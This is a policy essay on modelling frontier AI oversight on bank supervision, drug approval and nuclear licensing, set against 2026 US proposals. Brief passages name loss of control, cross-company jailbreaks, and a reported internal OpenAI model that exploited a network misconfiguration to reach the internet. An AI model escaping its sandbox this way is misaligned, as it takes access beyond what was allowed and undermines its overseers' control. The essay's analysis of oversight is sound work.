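# Proposals to model frontier AI oversight on prudential financial regulation

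## Prudential regulation of banks and the proposals to apply it to AI

Prudential regulation is the set of rules and official oversight meant to keep banks, insurers and similar firms able to survive losses. Governments impose it to protect depositors, who could lose money if a bank failed, and the wider economy, which suffers when a large bank stops lending or making payments. Since 2023, lawyers, former officials, AI executives and members of the US government have proposed similar regulation for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

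These proposals became an active US policy issue in 2026. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suspend access to its newest systems, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). Silicon Valley leaders complained about this improvised approach. By July the White House was reviewing a plan for a standing regulator that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

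At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no federal prudential regime for frontier AI, and the binding duties came from the states. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; a New York law that takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. These laws work through disclosure, reporting and audits. Bank regulation also uses these tools, but its distinctive features are capital that the owners stand to lose and year-round supervision by officials.

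### A bank's balance sheet

A bank with $100bn of assets, mostly loans and bonds, might fund them with $95bn from depositors and other creditors and $5bn from its owners. The bank must repay the creditors in full, but it has not promised to repay the owners anything. The owners' $5bn, which comes from buying shares and leaving past profits in the business, is the bank's capital.

A bank's capital is its owners' stake, which acts as a loss-absorbing buffer for creditors. If borrowers default and the bank's assets lose value, the owners' stake shrinks first, and creditors lose nothing until it is gone. The bank lends this capital out along with its other funds rather than holding it as cash in a vault.

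Regulators then have to say how much is enough. A loan to a sound government is less likely to go bad than a loan to a property speculator, so the rules give each asset a risk weight, which is the percentage by which the asset counts. An asset with a weight of 100% counts in full, and an asset with a weight of 0% does not count at all. The capital ratio is capital divided by the risk-weighted total. If the imaginary bank's assets have an average risk weight of 50%, its $100bn counts as $50bn, and a 10% requirement means $5bn of capital:

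capital ratio = $5bn ÷ ($100bn × 50%) = 10%

If the bank replaced its safer assets with ones weighted at 100%, it would still have $100bn of assets but would need $10bn of capital.

Here is what happens to the bank after a moderate loss and after a severe one, if the average risk weight stays at 50%.

| | Before any loss | After a $3bn loss | After a $6bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100bn | $97bn | $94bn |
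| Debt to depositors and other creditors | $95bn | $95bn | $95bn |
| Capital | $5bn | $2bn | none, and $1bn short |
| Risk-weighted assets | $50bn | $48.5bn | $47bn |
| Capital ratio | 10% | about 4% | below zero |

The $3bn loss wipes out more than half of the owners' stake, but the depositors lose nothing. The bank is now in breach of its capital requirement and has to restore its capital ratio. It can sell new shares, keep its profits instead of paying dividends, or shrink. If it only shrank, it would have to cut its assets from $97bn to $40bn, because $2bn of capital supports only $20bn of risk-weighted assets. The $6bn loss makes the bank insolvent. It owns $94bn and owes $95bn, so its creditors (or the public insurer that guarantees many of their deposits) are $1bn short.

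Bank owners have an incentive to hold too little capital. If a bank earns $1bn in a good year on $5bn of capital, the return is 20%. If the owners could run the same bank on $2.5bn and borrow the rest, the return would be close to 40%, and others would bear any loss above $2.5bn. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, says the basic reason for regulating finance is to bring private interests into line with society's. Regulation also supports confidence in banks. Depositors who doubt a bank can withdraw their money at once, but the bank cannot call in its loans as quickly. The former Treasury official Graham Steele (2025) told Congress that regulation lets banks withstand falls in asset values, and that customers who know this have less cause for alarm.

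Banks have found ways around the ratio. Some large banks estimate risk with their own models, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that they have gained from choosing assumptions that make their assets look safe. The Basel Committee, an international group that sets standards for national supervisors to implement, responded by requiring that a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5% of the figure produced by the standard weights. For the imaginary bank this floor is $36.25bn, so it needs at least $3.6bn of capital, however low its own estimate is.

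### Rules, supervision and conduct

The 10% requirement is a rule that officials wrote in advance. It applies to every bank in its class, and an accountant can check whether a bank meets it. When specialists distinguish regulation from supervision, they use "regulation" to mean rules like this one.

Supervision is continuing oversight of a particular bank by officials who can see its non-public information and use judgement about when to step in. It exists because a bank can satisfy the rules and still be in trouble. For example, a government bond may carry a risk weight of zero and still lose a good deal of its value when interest rates rise. Peter Conti-Brown (2025), in *An Interview with Professor Peter Conti-Brown*, describes regulation and supervision as "two very different epistemologies of risk management", or ways of learning about risk. Rule-writers have to rely on what is true of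 banks in general, while supervisors learn about one bank by looking inside it.

The three main federal bank supervisors in the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, place teams inside the commercial banks they oversee. Chris Hughes writes in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* (roughly, "AI companies need close supervision") that supervisors meet staff and managers, read internal documents, follow daily operations and can compel a bank to correct problems they find. According to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the Federal Reserve in 2014 assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These teams spend most of their time on reports that the banks send in, some of them daily. They mainly judge whether the bank has a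 sound process for finding and managing its risks, and they examine the underlying data when a question is important or an answer looks incomplete.

Some writers use "supervision" to mean little more than checking that a firm obeys the rules. The legal scholar Peter Wills uses the term more broadly in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, as do most people who want to apply supervision to AI. For Wills, supervision has two elements that an official who can only check compliance lacks. Supervisors have the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it, which can mean giving informal advice, demanding changes or delaying a new product.

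Conduct regulation covers how a firm treats its customers and the markets it trades in, which is a separate matter from whether the firm is solvent. A broker can lie to clients about a bond and remain solvent, for example. The best-known US conduct body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), oversees broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. Its work includes running automated checks on reports of trades across US securities markets to look for manipulation. Brokers must also meet a capital rule, so conduct and prudential regulation overlap somewhat, but FINRA is not used as a model for keeping banks solvent.

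FINRA is also unusual because it is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that it relies on nearly a century of federal securities law, which it enforces along with its own rules, and on an agency that reviews its work. Anyone who proposes "a FINRA for AI" is therefore borrowing the organisational form of a conduct regulator but not its subject matter. Under the plan that Google's AI chief put forward in July 2026, the new body would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, whereas FINRA does no such testing of brokers' products.

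### The safety of one firm and the safety of the system

The capital ratio in the example applies to one bank. Microprudential regulation consists of rules and oversight that aim to keep an individual firm sound. Macroprudential regulation deals with risk that builds up across firms, even when each one looks sound by itself.

Regulators need to supervise the financial system as a whole as well as individual banks. A bank that has lost $3bn has good reason to sell assets, and for one bank that is prudent. But if ten banks hold similar assets and take similar losses, all ten try to sell at once. Prices fall, causing new losses at each bank, including any that followed the rules throughout. A supervisor who examined each bank separately could miss this risk entirely. After the 2008 crisis, regulators added tools to address it. One is an extra capital buffer that authorities can raise when lending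 grows unusually fast. Another is systemic designation, an official finding that a firm's failure would harm the whole system, which brings stricter requirements for that firm.

Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley, argues that current AI safety work is almost entirely microprudential, since it tests one model or judges one release at a time. As an example of what this misses, he cites jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Someone who finds one that works on one company's system may be able to use it on similar systems at other companies before they finish their own reviews. Developers may also share cloud providers, training data, testing suites and outside software, much as banks hold the same bonds and lend to each other. The comparison is plausible, but so far it is based only on these similarities. Mehta concedes that banking needed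 decades of reporting before anyone could measure such connections, and that equivalent measurements for AI do not yet exist.

### Frontier developers and the harms in question

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws and proposals define the class differently. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computing that went into training a model; Anthropic has proposed financial tests for the company; and the lawyer Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would for now include any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The class is small under any of these definitions. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts it at three to six US companies, fewer than the eight bank groups that received the fullest supervision from the Federal Reserve. Assigning a team of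 officials to every supervised firm is affordable only when there are few firms.

The proposals aim to prevent two kinds of harm. One is misuse, above all by people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names both in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he ties both to decisions inside the company: the safeguards it builds and tests, how carefully it trains a model, how well it can inspect what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, an overseer could examine these before any harm occurs. Hughes adds that AI systems might take over electricity grids, payment systems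 or transport, and he cites security breaches in the summer of 2026 as a sign that a small lapse of oversight in a laboratory can affect systems outside it.

Much of what people fear from AI is not on this list. Amodei also counts serious economic disruption among the risks. Hughes would have Congress start with model safety and leave the rest for later, and blames the failure to regulate social media on policymakers who tried to address every problem at once. That choice is defensible, but three former officials and policy specialists warn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the public will not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality and measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

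### What the proposals borrow

People who compare AI with banking often have different parts of banking in mind, and an argument for one part doesn't necessarily support another.

Some advocates want government supervisors to oversee AI companies. Wills proposes that the law bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision by public officials. Others favour an industry body. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has called for an industry-funded standards organisation modelled on FINRA, under federal supervision. The plan that Bessent helped to develop is similar, with the SEC overseeing the body.

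Under a third group of ideas, a developer would hold capital against the harm its systems might do, or post a bond that it would forfeit, and the amount would rise with the risk. Bessent's stated position stops short of this. He told a congressional committee in September that the way to guarantee safety is to hold AI companies "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Liability determines who owes compensation, while capital requirements are meant to ensure that the company has the money to pay it.

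Some proposals adapt the ratios and tests of bank regulation without requiring AI companies to set aside money. Mehta would score each AI deployment for risk and require more testing, auditing or restrictions as the score worsens, so that safety work plays the role that capital plays in a bank. Hughes would adopt the stress test, which estimates how a firm would fare in a severe hypothetical event. The largest US banks must show each year that they could survive a deep recession, and Hughes wants AI companies to show that their staff could override or shut down a system in an emergency they had not seen in advance.

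US law requires bank supervisors to take set steps as a bank's capital falls through set levels. This scheme, called prompt corrective action, prevents officials from delaying in the hope that things improve. Mehta's design has a similar trigger. If a model crosses a danger threshold declared beforehand, controls tighten without waiting for the slower measures to catch up.

Some proposals for AI oversight draw on models outside finance. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Hassabis's plan with two others. Amodei proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. By September, Hughes reports, Amodei was also citing bank supervision as a precedent for giving outside experts permanent desks, company laptops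 and nearly full access inside AI companies.

All of these borrowings face the same difficulty, which is that the danger from a frontier developer does not follow its finances as a bank's does. A bank endangers others mainly when it cannot pay what it owes, and the loss is in dollars and falls on the owners first. A very profitable AI company could release a model that helps a small group make a pathogen, while a bankrupt one might hurt only its investors and suppliers. Regulators could not distinguish the two by their ratio of capital to assets, however well they measured it.

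Part of the case for bank regulation also applies to AI. A developer that releases a model early keeps the revenue, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people who never dealt with the company. The owner of a bank with thin capital is in much the same position. Capital requirements work in banking because money can make a creditor whole. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that, if the AI companies' own warnings are to be believed, regulation has to deal with harms that are "irreversible and largely uncompensable". A capital buffer cannot undo such harms, but an official's right to read internal documents and ask awkward questions does not depend on whether money can compensate for the harm. Each tool of bank regulation therefore has to be judged by what it does for a bank and whether it is still useful against dangers other than insolvency.

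## Bank supervision compared with drug approval and nuclear licensing

People who want stricter oversight of AI also point to two other US systems, drug approval and nuclear power plant licensing. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies to have a federal charter, as national banks do. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the idea, arguing that AI companies should have to accept conditions set by the public before they operate, as banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants already do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Drug approval depends on evidence about a product and nuclear licensing on evidence about a plant, while a chartered bank mostly has to keep satisfying its supervisors.

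### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first reviews a drug long before it goes on sale. A company that wants to test a compound on people must show the agency its laboratory and animal results and describe the trials it plans. The FDA then decides whether the compound is reasonably safe to test on people, according to Pew's *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014).

Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials, with up to several hundred patients, look for side effects and signs that the drug works. Phase 3 trials have 300 to 3,000 participants and provide most of the safety data, because larger and longer trials are more likely to reveal side effects that are rare or slow to appear, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

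Vial's *Examining the Journey of a New Drug from Discovery to FDA Approval* estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1 and 33% pass phase 2. The FDA estimates that 25% to 30% pass phase 3. At these rates, of 100 drugs that enter human trials, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven reach the final review. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, estimates that the average time from early laboratory work to approval is 8.5 years. Phase 4 trials continue after approval, with several thousand patients.

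### Nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a particular plant on a particular site. Under the older of its two procedures, a company needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating licence before it starts the reactor. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the company submits a safety analysis that covers the design, the site and the plant's response to hypothetical accidents. NRC staff and an independent committee of experts review the analysis separately, and the agency must hold a public hearing before it grants the construction permit. A newer procedure combines the two permissions, but the company still cannot run the plant until the NRC verifies that the plant has passed the tests written into the licence.

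The licence lasts for up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time, according to its *Backgrounder on Subsequent License Renewal*. Nuclear regulation already resembles bank supervision in that inspection continues throughout. Since 1978 the NRC has stationed its own resident inspectors at the plants. Each plant has at least two, who visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch repairs and hear safety concerns from employees. They may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and the NRC discourages them from socialising with the people they inspect.

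Nuclear regulators also quantify risk. Core damage frequency is the estimated chance, per reactor per year, of an accident that damages the reactor's core. NRC staff worked with an objective of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material (NRC 1997). At the first rate, 100 reactors would average one core damage accident a century. There are too few accidents to count, so engineers calculate these odds from models of how parts and people fail. The NRC has advised caution about any estimate below 1 in 100,000.

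| | Drug approval | Nuclear licensing | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials oversee | A drug | A plant on its site | The whole firm |
| When they step in | Before human trials and again before sale | Before construction, before operation, then daily | At the charter, then continuously |
| Who has to make the case | The company, for safety and effectiveness | The company, for the design and the site | Mostly the supervisors, who have to find the problem |
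| What they measure | Effects on trial patients | Compliance with design rules, and core damage frequency | Capital ratios and the quality of risk management |
| What happens after approval | Phase 4 trials | Resident inspectors, and renewal after 40 years | Supervision for as long as the bank exists |

### The case for the bank template

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) that drug approval suits a product that stays the same after approval. They point out that a shipped drug cannot ordinarily become more dangerous because of something its maker does next, but a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think AI is more like banking in this respect. A developer can change a model after release or connect it to new tools, and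 outsiders keep finding ways past its safeguards, so an approval may reveal little about the system people are using a few months later.

The essay on dedicated continuous supervision gives three explanations for why only finance and nuclear power have officials who watch individual firms or plants all year. First, companies learn to satisfy fixed reporting requirements without reducing the risk, and this is harder to do when officials can ask for any document. Second, a large bank or a reactor takes years to understand, so regulators need staff who study nothing else. Third, conditions at a bank or plant can worsen quickly between scheduled inspections.

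The essayist believes all of this carries over to AI, but has some doubt about gaming, because it isn't clear which features of an industry encourage it. Speed is probably the strongest of the three points. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but the essayist expects the worst dangers to arise earlier, when a company uses its most advanced models for its own research.

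Because such oversight is expensive, the essayist adds two conditions, that accidents must be very costly and that there must be few firms to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear plants, and the NRC has about 150 resident inspectors. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of its teams for the eight largest banking groups in 2014, or 120 to 160 in total. At the same rate, three to six AI developers would need between 45 and 120. These numbers are small, although finding people with the right skills would be harder than funding their salaries. The essayist also concedes that finance and nuclear power may have this kind of oversight for political reasons, such as public fear of reactors, and that two industries are not many to generalise from.

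### Regulating the company or the model

Beyond the comparison with banks, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI law should apply to companies rather than to models above some technical threshold. They call this entity-based regulation.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question, and a much smaller version that beat many larger models at coding. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Setting any such threshold also requires answering awkward accounting questions, such as whether to count the computing used in a failed training run.

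Some risks are not tied to a particular model. For example, a foreign government could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. They suggest instead that the law cover companies based on, for example, their yearly research spending, and require them to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities they have found in any of their systems. Under this approach, nobody would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

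The argument is persuasive about what the law should cover, but it doesn't establish how strict the law should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, with options ranging from simple disclosure to licensing like that for nuclear plants. Jayapal's framework shows that the two questions are separate, because it would regulate companies through charters and also require federal approval before a company releases a high-risk system.

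### A model used only inside its developer

A company could now plausibly train a powerful model, never sell it, and use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, according to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026).

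A rule that applies only at release would not cover a model while a company uses it only internally. Such a rule would also be a poor copy of drug approval, which requires a company to get permission before the first human trial. An AI law could similarly require permission before a company uses a new model in its own research. Lorica, a commentator who is generally wary of new regulation, finds a required evaluation before internal use practical in principle, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before they use it internally. Public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to the company's research tools.

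Nuclear licensing is a fairly good fit for AI models that could cause harm before they are sold. A reactor endangers its neighbours whether or not anyone buys the electricity, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a permit for construction and inspects the plant during operation. The AI equivalent would be a permit for a large training run, followed by on-site inspections. The application would be harder to complete for a model than for a reactor. A utility can describe its reactor in detail before construction, whereas a developer may not know what a model can do until training is finished, and sometimes not even then.

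Of the three templates, bank supervision gives officials the best chance of noticing a problem that nobody had foreseen, because it does not depend on a forecast. Supervisors could read internal test results and activity logs, ask who approved a model's access to the training systems, and return the next week. This protects the public only if they can also order the company to stop. Anthropic has given researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like an employee's, but access alone does not let an outsider give that order.

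### An open-weight model released once

The other case is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Bank supervision works mainly by correcting problems over time, so it is weak when copies of a model stay in use after a flaw is found. A supervisor who found a flaw a month after release could fine the company or demand a better process for the next model, but could not remove those copies. The developer might also be too small for the law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could leave a gap if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier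 models for defence.

Drug approval is a useful comparison for open-weight models because the main decision comes before release. Its later stages are much less relevant, since doctors can stop prescribing a drug that Phase 4 trials show to be harmful, but officials monitoring an open-weight model could not halt the damage they found. The review before release would therefore have to be stricter than for a model that stays on its developer's servers, and testers would have to consider how users could modify the model. Nuclear licensing adds little to the comparison, because regulators could not shut down a model held by thousands of people the way the NRC can shut down a plant.

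Wills proposes a supervisor with the power to delay a product. Such a supervisor could also stop an open-weight release, but it would then be acting much as the FDA does.

### The burden of proof

The best argument for approval is that uncertainty about a model's safety delays the developer instead of endangering the public. Suppose that tests leave a one-in-five chance that a model would give real help to someone making a pathogen. An approval system would require the developer to do more work before anyone could use the model, whereas supervision would let the model go ahead unless an official could justify stopping it.

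Letting an activity run and correcting problems as they appear makes sense when the early damage is small enough to repair. The hypothetical bank that lost $3bn could still rebuild its capital before its depositors lost anything. The worst harms from AI might come without an earlier, repairable loss to serve as a warning.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) draws on the FDA to make a related argument that society does not rely on companies in other high-stakes industries to evaluate their own risks. This is a little too simple, because drug companies run their own trials. But the FDA controls the framework for those trials and makes the final decision, and AI developers face no equivalent.

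However, a regulator that approves products needs a standard to judge them by. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. There is no agreed test that would show a general-purpose model to be safe, so a duty to prove safety could block every model or become mere paperwork. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills treats supervision as a last resort, justified only where no other form of regulation would work, and concludes that frontier AI meets this condition. The essayist likewise thinks that the lack of agreed measures favours flexible officials over fixed rules. That is reasonable, but without such measures a supervisor also has little to cite when a company's lawyers disagree.

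The history of nuclear power suggests that regulation can begin before risk can be measured. Congress gave federal officials authority over reactor safety in 1954, but there was no method for quantifying it until 1975, and the NRC adopted its final safety goals only in 1986, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh. In the meantime officials made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection. AI regulators could try the same, but they would have a harder job, because reactor officials knew that the danger was the escape of radioactive material. The first step in the government's 1956 approach was to recognise every possible accident that could cause such an escape, and nobody knows how to write a similar list for a general-purpose model.

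Agreed performance measures also let a regulator reduce oversight when performance improves. In March 2026 the NRC, citing 25 years of improving performance, adopted changes that, together with related ones, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It kept the two resident inspectors at each plant. An AI supervisor would have no comparable record for deciding when to reduce its oversight.

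### Reviews before release in the 2026 plans

Many 2026 plans mix the templates, usually by adding a review before release to continuing oversight. President Trump's executive order in June created a 30-day review for the models most capable of cyberattacks, but companies take part voluntarily and the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some companies wanted about 14, according to The Tribune's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review*. Hassabis's plan for an industry body also includes a 30-day review.

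A review like the one in Trump's order takes place before release, as drug approval does, but it does not require anyone to show that the model is safe. If officials are still unsure after 30 days, the company can release the model anyway. The review may still be useful, since officials could warn the owners of vulnerable systems. It is also hard for outsiders to judge, because the White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, although review before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterward.

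Jayapal's framework combines the stricter parts of all three systems. Companies would need a charter that must be renewed every ten years, and federal approval for each high-risk system after tests in isolated government facilities. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. The framework is not yet a bill, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it doesn't define "AI company".

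## Broad legal standards and supervisors' discretion

AI reviewers have no agreed test of safety, and bank examiners have long worked without a precise one either. US banking law lets examiners act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase that Congress never defined. Advocates of AI supervision would give officials a similarly broad standard.

### The safety-and-soundness standard

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act allows federal bank agencies to act against a bank for unsafe or unsound practices even if the bank has broken no specific rule. Suppose the imaginary bank with $100bn of assets has lent $30bn to hotels in one city. It meets its 10% capital requirement, and no rule in this example caps lending by city. An examiner who thinks a slump in tourism could sink the bank can still press it to lend less there.

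Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that Congress has never specified how safe banks should be. Eliminating all risk would leave banks holding government bonds and making no loans, so examiners have always had to decide how much risk to tolerate.

Bank supervisors' legal powers grew slowly. In the decades after 1863, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) could demand that a bank stop an imprudent practice, but its legal remedy was to close the bank, and only if the bank had also broken the banking statute. Closing a bank over a modest fault would have cut off credit to its borrowers, so the OCC sometimes held back. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began with a similarly drastic remedy, ending a bank's deposit insurance. Congress authorised the agencies to issue cease-and-desist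 orders and remove bank officials in 1966, and added fines in 1978, so examiners can now escalate in steps.

| Step | What officials do | Legally binding | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Suggest an improvement | No | No |
| Matter requiring attention | Tell the bank to correct a particular problem | No | No |
| Cease-and-desist order | Order the bank to stop a practice or repair its effects | Yes | Yes |
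| Fine or removal | Penalise the bank, or remove one of its officials | Yes | Yes |
| End of deposit insurance | Withdraw the guarantee that most banks need to operate | Yes | Yes |

Tarullo writes that most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, yet it usually changes what the bank does. The bank knows that the agency can escalate and that the bank needs official approval for mergers and new branches. A bank that faces a formal order can demand a hearing and then appeal to a federal court, but it has no comparable route to court over a private finding.

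Supervisors keep these findings private. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) describe bank supervisors as having used their judgement mostly in secret for over 160 years. Secrecy encourages banks to be candid and prevents an examiner's concerns from starting a bank run. The second reason mostly doesn't apply to AI companies, which have no depositors, but they have another reason for secrecy, because a published account of a weak safeguard could help someone get past it.

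### How US agencies narrowed the standard in 2026

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define "unsafe or unsound practice" by regulation for the first time. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. According to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice must depart from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" to meet the definition. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits.

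The rule also makes it harder to issue a matter requiring attention. The OCC and FDIC (2026) want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

An examiner worried about the hotel loans would now have to tie the worry to material financial harm. A formal finding would be harder to justify if the only complaint were that the bank's loan committee kept poor records. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* favours the change because it could reduce overreach by examiners and the cost of complying with findings that are officially non-binding, but cautions that much depends on implementation. Tarullo expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders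 take a light-touch approach or cut resources sharply, and he cites a press report that the Federal Reserve planned to shrink its supervision staff by 30%. He also finds that the failings behind the bank collapses of 2023 built up under appointees of both parties. The rule took effect too recently to settle the disagreement.

US bank agencies have recently told their examiners to give less weight to a bank's processes. This matters for proposals to model AI oversight on bank supervision, because an AI supervisor would mostly examine process, such as how a company tests its models, who can overrule the safety staff and whether anyone reads the activity logs.

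An AI statute would also have to drop the financial part of the definition, because a solvent AI company can still be dangerous. The word "likely" is too narrow. Few lawyers would apply it to a 2% chance of a disaster that killed thousands of people, although most people would want someone to intervene. The wording about the insurance fund is a better model, since a risk can be material without being probable. An AI statute might forbid practices that present a material risk of serious harm to the public.

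### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills starts with the two elements of supervision, access to information and discretion. He accepts that giving officials discretion is risky. To justify supervision, he requires that its goal matter more than the risks of discretion, that supervision can achieve that goal, and that no other form of regulation would work.

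His next premise is that supervision suits complex, changing fields in which companies know more than the government, such as aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection. Officials who work closely with companies build expertise and can change their approach without waiting for a new regulation.

Wills then argues that frontier AI is such a field. Developers know about new capabilities before outsiders do, and they use unreleased models themselves. Detailed rules would soon be out of date. The most serious risks are still speculative, so strict rules might impose large costs to prevent something that never happens. Supervisors could instead watch for warning signs and act only if they saw some.

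He therefore proposes a ban on large training runs by unsupervised developers. The ban would give the officials their leverage, because a company that shut them out could not legally train its next model.

Supervisors would begin with regular reports on a company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more documents, interview staff and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only share good safety practices between developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. The full paper, quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, adds the power to undo a deployment. Wills would also let supervisors stagger access to a model to give safety-critical institutions time to prepare.

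The argument is weakest where it uses officials' ignorance to justify giving them discretion. If officials know less than companies do, that is a good reason to let them inspect the companies, but it is not by itself a reason to trust their judgement about what they find. Wills's answer is partly that he expects officials to learn for a while before they use their stronger powers. That works only if the first serious danger arrives after they have learned enough.

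*Clinical supervision* (Sam Woods, 2026) explains bank supervision in a way that fits AI less well. Woods, then head of the UK's prudential regulator, argues that a bank is inseparable from its product because a deposit is a debt the bank owes. The public therefore has an unusual interest in the health of the bank itself. An AI company's product does not depend on its finances in this way, since another firm could buy its models out of bankruptcy and keep running them. If Woods is right, the success of bank supervision is weaker evidence that supervision would work for AI. This does not affect Wills's argument, which depends on the gap in knowledge, not on deposits. Woods also observes that UK energy and water regulators have begun to adopt elements of supervision.

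### A capability that no rule mentions

Suppose a developer's internal tests show that its new model can imitate a person's voice and manner well enough to fool close relatives during an hour-long call. Suppose also that the law requires tests only for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Under this fixed rule, the company runs the two tests, files the results and releases the model in full compliance. Officials may first hear of the imitation when victims of fraud complain. They can then amend the rule, but this can take months. The bank agencies' 2025 proposal to define a phrase they had used for decades took ten months to become a final rule, which took effect two months later.

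Under an open standard, a supervisor who reads the company's internal test reports can act before release. She might begin by asking what Federal Reserve teams ask banks, according to the essay on dedicated supervision: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" If the answer did not convince her, her staff could try to reproduce the test. She could then tell the company privately to block imitation of real people, or to give banks and telephone companies time to prepare. If the company refused, she could order a delay, which the company could challenge.

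The company would have a good defence if Congress had copied the 2026 bank definition. No generally accepted standards exist for handling an ability nobody has seen before, so the company could argue that it had not departed from any. An AI standard would have to refer to foreseeable harm instead of industry custom.

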